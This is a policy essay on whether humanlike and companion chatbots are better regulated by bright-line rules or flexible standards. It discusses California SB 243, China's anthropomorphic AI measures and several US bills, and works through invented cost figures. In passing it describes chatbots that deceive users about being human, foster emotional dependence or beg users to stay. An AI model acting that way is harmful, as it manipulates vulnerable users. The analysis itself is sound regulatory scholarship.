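# Bright-line rules and flexible standards for regulating humanlike AI

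## Rules, standards and humanlike AI interfaces

A humanlike interface is the user-facing side of an AI system whose words, voice, appearance or behaviour resemble a person's. Nearly all chatbots have one to some degree, and companion chatbots, which can keep up a social or emotional relationship with a user, depend on it. Lawmakers recently began regulating these interfaces directly. California enacted a companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), in October 2025. In April 2026 five Chinese agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July. Lawmakers have to decide how to word such requirements as well as what to require of companies. They can set an exact trigger, such as a number of hours, or they can name a harm and let regulators and courts decide case by case who has caused it. Lawyers call this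 the choice between rules and standards, and they were debating it long before chatbots were regulated.

### Rules and standards

Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, uses speed limits to explain the difference between rules and standards. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule, because whether a driver has broken it depends only on whether they went faster than 65. An order to drive "no faster than is reasonable" is a standard, because a judge has to decide what speed was reasonable given the rain, the traffic and the state of the road.

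A rule (or bright-line rule) is a legal command whose content lawmakers fix before anyone acts, so that applying it takes only a finding of fact. Judges or regulators give a standard most of its content later, when they apply it to a case. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of the choice between the two, Kaplow (1992) separates this difference in timing from how simple or detailed a law is. A speed limit with many exceptions for lorries, fog and school hours is complicated, but it is still a rule, because drivers can work out before setting off what limit applies in each situation.

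Chatbot laws also include both rules and standards. SB 243, which AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025) reproduces in full, requires an operator (the company that makes the chatbot available) to send reminders to any user it knows to be a minor. At least every three hours of continuing interaction, a reminder must tell the user to take a break and state that the chatbot is not human. An inspector can tell from the logs alone whether the reminder was sent. Article 8 of the Chinese Measures, by contrast, forbids operators ("providers" in the Chinese text) from catering to users so excessively that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage the users' real relationships. Logs alone can't show whether an operator has violated this standard, because someone has to decide how much catering is excessive, what counts as dependence, and whether the chatbot or something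 else damaged the user's friendships.

Even the structure of the Chinese provision is open to argument. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text, treats catering, dependence and damaged relationships as a single violation. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), an English-language report, joins them with "or", which would make each a separate violation.

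Korobkin describes a spectrum from rules to standards, and few laws sit at either end. Laws also move along it after they are enacted. Courts may excuse a driver who speeds to avoid a collision or to get a sick friend to hospital, and if they add enough unforeseen exceptions, the speed limit becomes little more than a starting point. Standards can also become more like rules through precedent. Suppose landlords must provide "habitable" apartments and a court finds that an apartment without heat fails the test. Once later courts treat that decision as binding, the standard contains a rule about heat. The same could happen to Article 8. If regulators punished a few operators over chatbots that act jealous of a user's friends, other operators would soon treat simulated jealousy as flatly illegal.

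Most statutes also mix the two forms from the start, sometimes in one sentence. SB 243 requires a notice whenever a "reasonable person" would be misled into believing that the chatbot is human. The trigger is a standard, and the required response is close to a rule. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), a law firm's briefing, notes that the statute doesn't explain the test. Since users can sue, the firm suggests that companies may want to give the notice even where they think many people would realize the chatbot isn't human. An operator that takes this advice replaces the standard with its own rule of always disclosing. Korobkin expects such caution from anyone who dislikes risk and can't tell where the line is. Here the excess caution only adds a line of text, but it would do more harm if the uncertain duty concerned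 a feature that users wanted. Rules also take more work to write than standards but less work to apply.

Lawmakers write a rule before they see the cases it will govern, so it will fit some of them badly. An over-inclusive rule forbids harmless conduct, and an under-inclusive one misses harmful conduct. Korobkin illustrates under-inclusion with an imagined ordinance against noise above 100 decibels after ten at night. A reveller who plays his stereo at 99 decibels beside an open window, six inches from a sleeping neighbour, breaks no law. Quieter revellers may even turn their music up towards the limit. To illustrate over-inclusion, he imagines a rule that makes every manufacturer of a product install a particular safety device, including a manufacturer whose design makes the device redundant.

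California's reminder misses some minors who may need it and reaches others who don't. A fourteen-year-old who spends two and a half hours with a companion chatbot every evening and then logs off may never see it. A seventeen-year-old who is three hours into writing a fantasy story with one, and has never doubted that it is software, will see it anyway. Missing the fourteen-year-old is the more serious failure, since interrupting the seventeen-year-old is only a minor burden. Korobkin makes a similar point about a ban on leaving any garbage in a park, which covers scraps that would rot harmlessly but burdens picnickers so little that the excess hardly matters.

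A standard can in principle avoid both errors, because the person applying it can fit the answer to the case. But judges and regulators make mistakes, save effort or pursue their own agendas, and people adjust to the mistakes they expect. Drivers who think the police fine people for safe speeds will drive slower than they need to. Similarly, an operator worried about Article 8 might remove the warmth from a product, even for lonely users who were doing well with it.

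### Precision and strictness

Arguments about AI law tend to confuse precision with strictness, partly because "bright line" sounds tough and "reasonable" sounds lenient. Precision is how well an operator can tell in advance what the law requires. Strictness is how much the law takes away from the operator, which can be a whole product, one feature or a corner of the screen. The size of the fine is a separate matter. The experts in the Economic Information Daily report credit the Chinese Measures with "clear safety red lines", but the list that follows includes the ban on excessive catering, which is severe but hardly clear.

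All four combinations already exist in the two laws:

| | Mild | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise** | California: remind a known minor at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | China: no virtual partners or virtual relatives for minors |
| **Vague** | California: give notice if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human | China: no excessive catering that induces emotional dependence |

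The placements are approximate. The Chinese ban, in Article 14, covers virtual "intimate relationships" and gives partners and relatives as examples, so a virtual best friend is a borderline case. A virtual girlfriend for a fifteen-year-old is clearly covered, so the operator can't offer one, and nobody has to show that it caused harm.

Vagueness and strictness need to be kept separate because objections to one are often aimed at the other. The objections that operators can't plan and that officials get too much discretion are about vagueness, so they have little force against the ban on virtual partners. Objecting that a law deprives people of something they value is about strictness, and has little force against a notice, even one with a vague trigger.

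### What makes an interface humanlike

"Humanlike" covers several things that a designer can switch on separately, and it helps to sort them into four layers.

The first layer is identity, which covers who or what the system claims to be or lets the user assume it is. Examples include a human name, a home town or a denial of being software.

Voice and appearance make up the second. Natural speech and an animated face are the obvious cases, but *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) also counts much slighter cues as humanlike, even a login form that shakes when someone types the wrong password.

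Third, an interface can express feelings. An exercise app that displays "I believe in you! Keep going!" does this mildly, and a chatbot that professes love does so strongly.

The fourth layer is the simulated relationship, in which the system takes a lasting role in the user's life. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI systems built to imitate people, cites apps that offer AI girlfriends, husbands, therapists and parents. Legal definitions of a companion chatbot vary by law but rely heavily on this layer.

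How human a system looks and what it claims about itself can vary independently. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) proposes a scale that grades systems by their claims about themselves. A plain robot vacuum is at level 0. A level 1 system has humanlike features but is open about being a machine, such as a human-shaped service robot that keeps reminding people it is just a robot. At level 2, the system uses "I", hints at intentions of its own and leaves the user's assumptions uncorrected. At level 3, it claims emotions, desires or a lasting self. A robot with a human face can therefore rank below a plain text box that produces the sentence "I will miss you". Babel and colleagues would make level 1 the norm for most products and accept level 3 only in rare emergencies, such as talking someone out of suicide.

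The separation limits what lawmakers can do with any one measure. A disclosure duty, which legally requires telling people that they are dealing with AI, works on the identity layer. SB 243 does not stop a companion chatbot from delivering its three-hour reminder and then immediately going back to telling the user how much it missed them.

People see persons in machines whether or not anyone designed the machines that way. Díaz and colleagues therefore reserve "humanlikeness" for the maker's design choices and "anthropomorphism" for what users perceive. Even simple cues can prompt this perception. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment by the psychologists Heider and Simmel, whose subjects watched triangles and circles move about and described pursuit, conflict and fear. They also cite users of ELIZA, an early and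 very simple chatbot, who credited it with understanding. They propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the way people respond to current systems. People sense a mind behind fluent, responsive text, much as they see faces in clouds, and may do so even when they know the text comes from a program.

Large language models blur the line between design and perception further. Olteanu and colleagues observe that a system trained on huge amounts of human writing will seem human even if its developers never intended it to. A law can regulate what developers do, but not how users instinctively react. Violations of a design rule, such as a ban on virtual partners, are fairly easy to prove, but the rule doesn't cover users who become attached to an ordinary assistant. The reasonable-person test, which targets perception, tracks deception more closely but holds operators responsible for reactions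 they only partly control.

Researchers disagree about whether the user's impression is always a mistake. Babel and colleagues call artificial selfhood "at present, an explicit lie", which is hard to reconcile with their own statement that they remain agnostic about AI sentience. Freire and colleagues are more careful and hold that some psychological descriptions of AI may turn out to be warranted. Lawmakers can avoid most of this dispute by regulating only the identity layer, since a chatbot presented as a woman named Anna misleads people whichever theory of mind is correct. If they also regulate expressed feelings, the charge of deception depends on a view about what the machine lacks.

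### Harms, benefits and the three regulatory moves

Regulators and their advisers mostly cite three harms. The first is deception about who is speaking, which is the concern behind every notice requirement. The second is misplaced trust. Olteanu and colleagues review work in which people who relate to a system as a person rely too much on its output and overestimate its abilities. The third is emotional dependence, which gets the most weight in China. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Chinese policy discussions often bring up Character.AI, an American companion app that parents have sued over teenagers' suicides. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, issued in September 2025, lists "addiction and dependence on anthropomorphic interaction AI products" as a risk.

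The benefits of humanlike AI come partly from the same features as the harms. Developers add humanlike touches to make products easier and more comfortable to use, but Olteanu and colleagues note that they also do so to raise engagement and trust. Trust is good for users when the system deserves it, and engagement is hard to tell from the early stages of dependence. Humanlike AI can also help people who have few other places to turn. Chinese regulators acknowledge this in Article 6 of the Measures, which encourages operators to expand into companionship for the elderly, services for children and support for people with special needs. Babel and colleagues add children's learning tools, where a sense of company may help the child learn. A lawmaker therefore can't simply find the harmful feature and remove it, because a warm voice that comforts one user may lead another to contact family less.

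Lawmakers have responded by banning features, requiring disclosure or imposing open duties. The Chinese Measures do all three, as the article-by-article summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) shows. Article 14 bans virtual partners and relatives for minors. Article 18 requires operators to tell users clearly that they are dealing with AI. The open duties are in Article 8, which addresses dependence, and Article 10, which forbids operators from designing a service to replace real social contact or control users' psychology.

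An earlier version of California's SB 243 contained a broader mix of rules and standards than the enacted law. A California Assembly committee's analysis of that version describes a duty to take reasonable steps against chatbots that give rewards at unpredictable intervals or encourage "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The earlier version also required a reminder for every user at the start of each interaction and every three hours after that. The legislature dropped the engagement duty before enactment and kept the three-hour reminder only for users the operator knows to be minors. The enacted law still has some open wording, requiring operators to take "reasonable measures" to keep companion chatbots from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

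## What rules and standards cost to write, follow and apply

Someone has to pay to work out what a law requires, whether it is a rule or a standard. To require a reminder every three hours, California lawmakers had to choose three hours rather than two or six. They did not have to make such a choice for the engagement duty they dropped. If that duty had passed, every operator's lawyers would have had to work out which rewards and nudges it covered, and judges would later have had to decide the same question.

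Economists of law developed a theory of who bears the costs of a law and when. Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, treated a law's precision as something lawmakers can choose by comparing costs. Kaplow later used the same approach to compare rules with standards.

### Paying once or paying every time

Kaplow argues that rules typically cost more to create, because lawmakers have to find out in advance which conduct to forbid. Standards cost more to follow and apply, because people have to predict how officials will interpret them each time they act, and officials have to interpret them in each dispute. Lawmakers work out a rule's content once, but the cost of interpreting a standard recurs, so which form is cheaper depends largely on how often the law will govern people's conduct.

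Millions of people drive every day, so a legislature that studies safe speeds once saves each driver from having to do it. A town that expects one circus parade in ten years would waste its time drafting detailed rules for elephants. It can require the circus to take reasonable care and, if an elephant causes damage, let a judge decide whether it did.

Kaplow argues that people are more likely to do what a law requires if they can find out cheaply what that is. Someone who faces a standard must buy advice or guess. A crude rule can therefore produce better conduct than a standard that judges would apply wisely, because an operator designing a chatbot now can't use a judgment that will come three years later.

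Kaplow argues that rules can be complicated, so people often blame rules in general for a poor fit that comes from simplicity. SB 243 could have set one reminder interval for thirteen-year-olds, a longer one for seventeen-year-olds and a shorter one for both after midnight. That rule would fit better, but legislators would have had to learn more before writing it and operators would have had to build more to comply.

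### The price of a bad fit

Lawyers noticed the trade-off long before economists analyzed it. Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, traces it to Rudolf von Ihering, a nineteenth-century German jurist. Kennedy calls the quality that makes a command a rule "formal realizability". Lawyers since Ihering have credited this quality with stopping officials from quietly deciding on improper grounds, such as political bias or a bribe, and with letting citizens plan.

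Kennedy uses the age of majority to illustrate the drawback of bright-line rules. Suppose lawmakers deny legal capacity to immature people because they think such people lack free will, and draw the line at 21. The rule will deny capacity to some younger people who have free will and grant it to some older people who lack it, and it requires officials to treat these people arbitrarily. Lawmakers who adopt it anyway expect that officials would do worse if they had to judge each person's free will directly.

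Officials can't freely correct a rule whenever it gives a bad result and still have a rule, as Schauer (1991) explains in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, which summarises the account in his book *Playing by the Rules*. He describes a rule as an entrenched generalisation, which officials follow even when doing so defeats its purpose. If they drop it whenever following it wouldn't serve its purpose, it is only a rule of thumb, and they are back to judging each case on its merits. Officials can also take a middle course, judging each case but counting the value of having a rule as one consideration. A regulator doing this might overlook a missing reminder to the seventeen-year-old novelist, after asking what other operators would conclude from that leniency.

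Schauer considers the effect on who holds power more important. A police officer who enforces a speed limit decides only how fast a car was going, but one told to "ensure safe driving" also decides what safe driving is. The three-hour reminder likewise leaves the decision with the legislature, while Article 8 of the Chinese Measures gives it to officials.

A rule that covers too much may be easier to correct than one that covers too little. In Schauer's example of a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign, letting in a well-behaved guide dog seems a modest use of discretion, while stretching the sign to cover bears and pigs seems a larger claim of authority. He adds that this impression depends on which official errors one fears more. If he is right, a regulator can more comfortably excuse a harmless chatbot that a rule covers than pursue a harmful one that it misses, which gives companies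 a reason to design products that fall just outside a definition.

Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, offers the most usable test of a well-drafted rule. It should be transparent, so that its audience agrees on what the words mean. It should be accessible, so that people can apply it without much effort. And it should be congruent, so that applying it produces the result the policymaker wanted. Diver tries three ways of telling airline pilots when to retire, and each has a close counterpart for minors who use companion chatbots:

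| Wording for pilots | Invented counterpart for chatbots | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No flying after the sixtieth birthday | A reminder every three hours | Fits many cases badly |
| No flying if the pilot poses an unreasonable risk of an accident | No unreasonably long sessions | People read it differently |
| No flying if tables of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on rule the pilot out | Limits read off tables of age, hour, school day and past use | Hard to apply |

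Amending the rule or the standard doesn't remove the trade-off. If lawmakers start from the age limit and exempt robust sixty-year-olds, they have to define robust. "Reasonably healthy" is vague again. Diver's deadpan alternative, the ability to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes, is clear but has little to do with flying. Lawmakers who start from "unreasonable risk" may add a list of factors, such as age, alertness and experience, but the list helps little unless they also define each factor and say how much weight it gets.

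A reader can't judge a rule by its wording alone. If everyone in aviation already took "unreasonable risk" to mean "over 60", a ban on pilots who pose an unreasonable risk would be as transparent as an age limit. Diver suggests giving a sample of the rule's audience the same hypothetical cases, a test that would suit chatbot laws well. The participants' agreement with each other measures transparency, their agreement with the policymaker measures congruence, and the time they take measures accessibility. Diver regards these measures as expensive proxies at best. Still, before a ban on inducing dependence took effect, a regulator could usefully give fifty compliance officers the same twenty chat logs and ask which ones violate it.

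Diver sorts the costs of precision into four groups, loosely following Ehrlich and Posner: how many people comply, how badly the rule fits its purpose, how much it costs to write and how much it costs to apply. Each favours a different wording. Where officials handle many disputes, the cost of applying the law matters most, which favours bright lines. Of four American agencies whose penalties Diver compared, the one responsible for mine safety had the largest caseload and the most transparent penalty standard. Clear wording also suits offences that are easy to hide. Where a mistake is very harmful, as with the death penalty or limits on speech, fit matters more and lawmakers should accept flexible or intricate wording.

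The same reasoning explains why laws often pair a precisely defined offence with a loosely defined penalty. Everyone in an industry has to read the definition of the offence, but only a few officials have to work out the penalty, and in far fewer cases.

In SB 243, California's legislature dropped an open duty about engagement and kept a numerical requirement. This fits less well with Diver's prediction that large rule-making bodies will prefer vague wording, because details are harder to agree on when a body has more members and their values differ more. But Diver is describing people who agree on the goal and disagree about the details, and an open duty may lose votes because some members don't want the duty at all.

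Diver based the article partly on a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. ACUS generally favoured precision. For example, it had urged the Securities and Exchange Commission to put its legal interpretations into rules where feasible. Diver concluded instead that the right degree of precision varies from rule to rule, and that generalisations about it are suspect.

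### A break-even number

A stripped-down version of Kaplow's argument fits on one line. A rule is cheaper than a standard when

N > D ÷ (S − M)

N is the number of operators the law covers, and D is the extra cost of drafting the rule. S is what the rule saves each operator and its regulator on legal advice and enforcement. M is the extra harm per operator that the rule causes by fitting badly. The formula applies only when S is larger than M.

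In an invented example, drafting costs $2,000,000 for the rule and $200,000 for the standard, so D, the extra cost of drafting the rule, is $1,800,000. Advice costs each operator $5,000 under the rule and $20,000 under the standard, so the rule saves $15,000. An enforcement case costs $20,000 under the rule, where the parties argue mainly about logs, and $200,000 under the standard, where they bring expert witnesses. If 2% of operators face a case, the expected saving is 2% of $180,000, or $3,600 per operator. S, the total saving per operator, is then $18,600.

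| Assumption | S − M | D | Rule is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule fits as well as the standard | $18,600 | $1,800,000 | about 97 operators |
| Extra misfit of $10,000 per operator | $8,600 | $1,800,000 | about 209 operators |
| The same misfit, and the rule must be written three times | $8,600 | $5,800,000 | about 674 operators |
| Extra misfit of $18,600 per operator | $0 | any | never |

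In the third row, technology changes, so lawmakers have to redraft the rule twice, at $2,000,000 each time, while judges update the standard as they apply it. The row slightly overstates the cost of rules, because a new draft should fit better than the old one and the table doesn't reduce the misfit.

About four fifths of the saving comes from advice, so most of a rule's benefit goes to operators that never face a case. The threshold rises more and more steeply as the cost of misfit grows. Raising that cost from nothing to $10,000 roughly doubles the threshold, and raising it to $18,000 pushes the threshold to 3,000 operators. At $18,600, the rule costs more than the standard however many operators there are.

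Misfit (M) can also be negative, because it compares the rule's errors with those of the standard as people actually apply it. Diver warns that vague wording is easily misinterpreted, so a clearer rule may only replace one kind of error with another. If operators and officials misread the standard so often that it does $5,000 more harm per operator than the rule would, the threshold falls to about 76.

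The formula leaves out what companies learn when a state fails to enforce, which Almendares and Gilbert (2021) studied in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*. If nobody punishes operators that skip the three-hour reminder, other operators can see fairly clearly that the state lacks the means to enforce it, and some will skip it too. A year without penalties under an open standard is harder to interpret, since the regulator may have found nothing excessive. That uncertainty may keep operators compliant even though the regulator couldn't act against them, which is a point in favour of standards for a regulator with a small budget.

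Kennedy would object to the whole exercise. He argues that the conflict between rules and standards can't be reduced to disagreement over how to apply a neutral calculus, because people's preferences about form go together with their views of what they owe each other. Individualists tend to like rigid rules, while people who think we have duties to look after one another are more willing to use standards. His claim is about private law, with contracts as his main example, but it carries over easily to chatbots. If a rule ignores a lonely adult who spends every evening with a companion chatbot, someone who believes that adults should choose their own companions will see little harm, while someone who believes that companies owe their customers care will see a serious omission. They would enter different numbers for M, and more research on chatbots would not fully settle the difference.

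### Operators, products or conversations

It is easy to count how often drivers choose a speed, because each driver does so on every trip. A chatbot operator decides once, in its code and training, and that decision governs every conversation the chatbot has. A few large operators account for billions of conversations, so whether Kaplow's model favors a rule or a standard depends heavily on whether one counts decisions or conversations.

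Suppose a law covers twelve large operators. At the invented prices, the rule saves $18,600 on each, or $223,200 in all, but costs $1,800,000 more to draft, so the standard is much cheaper. But lawyers advise on particular products, so a company that sells a general assistant, a companion app and a talking toy has three sets of questions to answer. If each of the twelve operators has ten products, and the formula counts each product as it counts an operator, the rule saves $2,232,000. That makes the rule cheaper if it fits as well as the standard. If each product brings $10,000 of misfit, the saving falls to $1,032,000 and the standard is cheaper.

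The count also changes when the law covers small companies that build companion apps on models rented from large ones. These companies add operators without adding many conversations, and they are the least able to pay $20,000 for a legal opinion on what "excessive" means.

The number of conversations also affects the result, because legal costs hardly grow with it but the harm from a poorly fitting law does. Suppose the twelve operators hold two billion conversations between them while the law is in force. The rule starts about $1,577,000 behind, or less than a tenth of a cent per conversation. If it prevents just a tenth of a cent more harm per conversation than the standard would, it comes out ahead. If it prevents a tenth of a cent less, it loses by more than $3,500,000. At this scale drafting costs and lawyers' fees matter little, and the result depends almost entirely on which form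 fits better. That weakens the usual argument that frequently regulated conduct should be governed by rules, because more conversations increase the losses from a bad rule as well as the gains from a good one.

It makes sense to count the cost of advice per product. Misfit is better counted per conversation for some harms, such as one false statement that the chatbot is human, and per user for others, such as dependence, which builds up in one person over months.

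Enforcement costs rise with the number of cases, which depends on who may bring them. SB 243 lets users sue, so the number of lawsuits can grow with the number of users even if there are few operators. In the invented figures, each case costs $180,000 less under the rule than under the standard, so ten cases would cover all of the rule's extra drafting cost.

Kennedy also draws a distinction that helps to estimate misfit. Some laws exist to stop conduct that lawmakers think is wrong. Others, which he calls formalities, leave people free to choose but make sure they know what they are choosing, as when the law requires a contract to be in writing. A plain notice that a chatbot is AI resembles a formality, because the user may read it and carry on, so its misfit is small. A ban on virtual partners for minors is closer to the first kind of law, and each case it wrongly covers takes away a choice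 that should have been allowed.

Kennedy also points out that complying with a formality always imposes some burden, and that it is often unclear whether lawmakers meant that burden to discourage people. California's reminder is ambiguous in this way because it informs users about the chatbot but also encourages them to leave by advising a break.

### When principles are more certain than rules

All the figures so far assume that operators find a rule easier to read than a standard. Braithwaite (2002), in *Rules and Principles*, denies that this is generally true. Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, accepts that rules give more certainty where the conduct is simple and stable and not much money is at stake. Where the conduct is complex and changing and involves large economic interests, he argues, principles give more. ("Principles" here are broad binding commands, much like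 the standards discussed above.)

He reasons that rules multiply over time. Lawmakers write a rule, well-advised companies find ways to comply with its wording while defeating its purpose, and lawmakers write another rule to close the gap. Each addition creates new boundaries to argue over. After enough rounds, nobody can say with confidence what the rules require as a whole, though each one is clear when read alone.

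Part of Braithwaite's evidence comes from nursing homes. Australian inspectors who worked with 31 broad standards agreed with one another remarkably well. American inspectors had hundreds of specific requirements, far too many to check, so a home's citations depended on which ones an inspector happened to pursue, and the precise wording did not make inspections predictable.

Kennedy had noticed a milder version of the problem. If a legal system sets different ages for voting, drinking, driving, marrying and making contracts, each age is clear, but borderline cases produce contradictions about which one applies. A single age of 18 for everything removes those contradictions. Operators may face a similar problem if they must comply with several chatbot laws that each define a minor, a companion and a session differently.

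Braithwaite's objection concerns S in the break-even formula. Suppose that a rulebook has grown until advice on it costs $25,000 per operator, against $20,000 for the standard. The rule then costs $5,000 more in advice but still saves $3,600 on enforcement, so S is minus $1,400. The rule can't break even with any number of operators, even if it fits perfectly.

Raban, in *The Fallacy of Legal Certainty*, also disputes the general belief that bright-line rules are more predictable than vague standards. For example, people with no legal training often have a fair idea of how to treat a lonely teenager decently without knowing how often a statute requires reminders.

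Chatbots as a whole fit Braithwaite's description because the technology is complex, changes every few months and involves a great deal of money. But some questions about them are simple, such as whether a chatbot told the user that it was software, and new models don't make that question harder. It is more complicated to decide whether a chatbot drew the user into dependence, which may look different with every release. His theory therefore supports rules for disclosure and principles for dependence, which is roughly how the Chinese Measures treat them.

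Braithwaite prefers to back a binding principle with non-binding rules, rather than use principles alone. A regulator might forbid operators to foster dependence and publish the three-hour break reminder as an example of good practice. An operator could skip the reminders if it protected users in some other way. Sending every reminder would not rule out liability if its chatbot then begged users to stay. Under a safe harbour, by contrast, following the listed steps protects the operator.

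The arrangement works only if regulators and companies keep talking, so that they come to share a view of what the principle means. Braithwaite's theory includes these conversations. Black (2008), in a working paper on principles-based regulation, describes this difficulty as a paradox of trust. Principles can build trust between regulators and firms, but they work only if that trust already exists.

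Ford (2010), writing on securities regulation, saw the 2008 financial crisis as a warning about relying on principles without an effective regulator, but thought a rush back to detailed rules would be the wrong response. Breedon, at the law firm Gowling WLG, similarly advises that principles work best with clear guidance, strong supervision and some "prescriptive anchors".

How well chatbot regulation meets this condition depends again on the number of operators. A regulator can meet a dozen large operators every month, though it may come to adopt their view of the problem if it talks mostly to them. It can't keep up such contact with hundreds of small apps, some of them run from abroad. Private lawsuits are even less suited to it, because a judge meets an operator once, long after the conduct, and can't follow up the next week to clarify. An open duty enforced only through users' lawsuits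 would therefore be as vague as a principle, without the regular contact that is supposed to make it clearer.

### Letting machines fill in the standard

If rules and standards differ mainly in the cost of legal advice and in how closely they fit each case, inexpensive machine prediction could change the comparison. Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, argue that such prediction will make it unnecessary to choose between the two. Lawmakers would enact a general goal. Machines would predict which conduct serves that goal in each situation and translate it into "a vast catalog of simple commands", and communication technology would send each person the relevant command before they act. A driver, for example, might see a speed limit set for the current road, weather and time of day. Such a command, which Casey and Niblett call a micro-directive, would give the driver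 the certainty of a rule and the lawmaker the close fit of a standard.

This seems easier to try with chatbots than on roads, because software already produces the conduct being regulated and a second program can check each reply before the user sees it. An operator subject to Article 8 could score every reply for its tendency to foster dependence, block those above some threshold and soften those just below it.

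Training the program is hard because it needs examples that someone has already judged excessive, and few exist under laws as new as SB 243 and the Chinese Measures. Dependence also does not show up in a single reply, so someone would have to follow users for months, link their later troubles to earlier conversations and rule out other causes. Operators hold most of the data for that. If they train the program, they largely write their own law. A regulator would need access to millions of intimate conversations to train it.

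Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* shares Casey and Niblett's premise that computers will make legal prediction easier, but argues that computation favours standards. Standards can evolve as judges apply them to new facts, but they leave people uncertain about how a court will rule. Better legal search and prediction reduce that uncertainty. An operator could ask a program how a court would probably rule, so nobody would need a catalogue of commands.

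The disagreement depends on what legal force the machine's output has. A judge can depart from the output if it is only a forecast, so the law goes on developing. If the output is a binding command, the operator can be certain it is safe as long as it obeys, but any mistake in the program becomes the law until somebody corrects it.

In the break-even formula too, cheaper prediction can favour either a rule or a standard. Suppose software cuts the cost of advice on the standard from $20,000 to $6,000, and the rule fits as well as the standard does. The rule then saves only $4,600 per operator, and the threshold rises from about 97 operators to about 391. But the same software could help lawmakers test draft rules on past conversations. If that cut the extra drafting cost to $300,000, the threshold would fall to about 65.

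## Which chatbots a law covers and how products escape it

The break-even formula depends on the number of operators that a law covers, so lawmakers must first define which operators are covered. A law's trigger is the set of facts that must hold before its duties apply. California's three-hour reminder applies only if the product is a companion chatbot, the operator knows that the user is a minor, and the interaction is continuing. The interval is exact, but an operator that is unsure whether its product is a companion chatbot can't tell whether it must give reminders.

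A vague trigger therefore cancels part of the savings from a precise duty. At the invented prices, each enforcement case costs $180,000 less under the rule, but that difference disappears if the parties need expert witnesses to argue whether a product is a companion chatbot. The saving per operator then falls from $18,600 to $15,000, and the rule needs about 120 operators to break even instead of 97.

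Lawmakers can use a bright-line rule to decide which chatbots a law covers. *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), a chart of pending bills, lists proposals in Utah and Nebraska that include at least a million monthly active users among their criteria. Anyone with the usage figures can check whether a product meets that threshold. But the number of users has little to do with harm, and a company could stay below the threshold by splitting one app into three brands. Most legislatures have instead tried to define companion chatbots by describing what they are.

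### Three ways to define a companion chatbot

*The Chatbot Moment* (2026), a survey by the privacy policy non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early in 2026. About half the year's bills dealt with companion chatbots. The survey sorts their definitions into three influential models, based on what a system can do, how it behaves, or what its developer intended.

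The enacted text of SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines companion chatbots by capability. A companion chatbot has a natural language interface, gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The interface requirement is close to a rule because there is little room to dispute whether a product accepts ordinary sentences. The social needs requirement is a broad standard. The statute mentions humanlike features and the ability to sustain a relationship, but introduces them with the word "including", so a court could treat them as examples or as requirements.

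Because the test concerns capability, an operator can't show that its chatbot falls outside the law by pointing to its advertising. Nearly any current language model can console someone after a bad day. Before the bill became law, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in a briefing, *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*, that the bill might cover website chatbots and virtual assistants with innocuous purposes.

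New York's law, S-3008C, defines the chatbots it covers by their behaviour. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) describes an "AI companion" as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or humanlike relationship by retaining information from earlier interactions to personalise later ones, asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions", and keeping up a dialogue about matters personal to the user. The first two conditions work much like rules, because an engineer can check whether the software stores past conversations and can find most unprompted questions about feelings by searching the logs. The words "designed to simulate" and "personal" are open to argument.

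The federal GUARD Act, a Senate bill that would bar minors from AI companions, was the survey's example of a definition by intent. As introduced in October 2025, it covered chatbots "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. The survey describes this model as covering systems designed or marketed for companionship, but the introduced text mentions only design. Advertisements would still be evidence of what a company designed its product to do, as would internal documents and staff messages. Purpose is a flexible standard here, but the operator knows the product's purpose better than anyone else. "Facilitate" is looser than "encourage", because an assistant built to discuss anything also facilitates emotional conversations.

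In May 2026, the Judiciary Committee reported a version of the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), or GUARD Act, that replaces the original intent test with a test of conduct. Under the new test, a chatbot is an AI companion if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction in either of two ways. The first is to show persistent affection or attachment towards the user, or to engage in interactions that involve the user's emotional disclosures. The second is to present a lasting persona and hold itself out as "a sentient being, fictional character, or social entity". State bills that copied the original text still use the intent test.

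Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use a much wider definition, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), which compared the laws that twelve states had passed by September. Their definitions include any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" through text, audio or video. Almost every chatbot does that, so most hard cases in these states depend on the exemptions.

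### Four products under the three definitions

The table applies the wording to four invented products. The assistant remembers past sessions but is sold for work and study. The persona app offers characters with names and back stories who profess affection. The customer-service bot belongs to an airline and responds sympathetically when a passenger mentions a bereavement. The toy is a bear that remembers a child's name and what upset the child last week. The entries are interpretations of the text, and a court might disagree with them.

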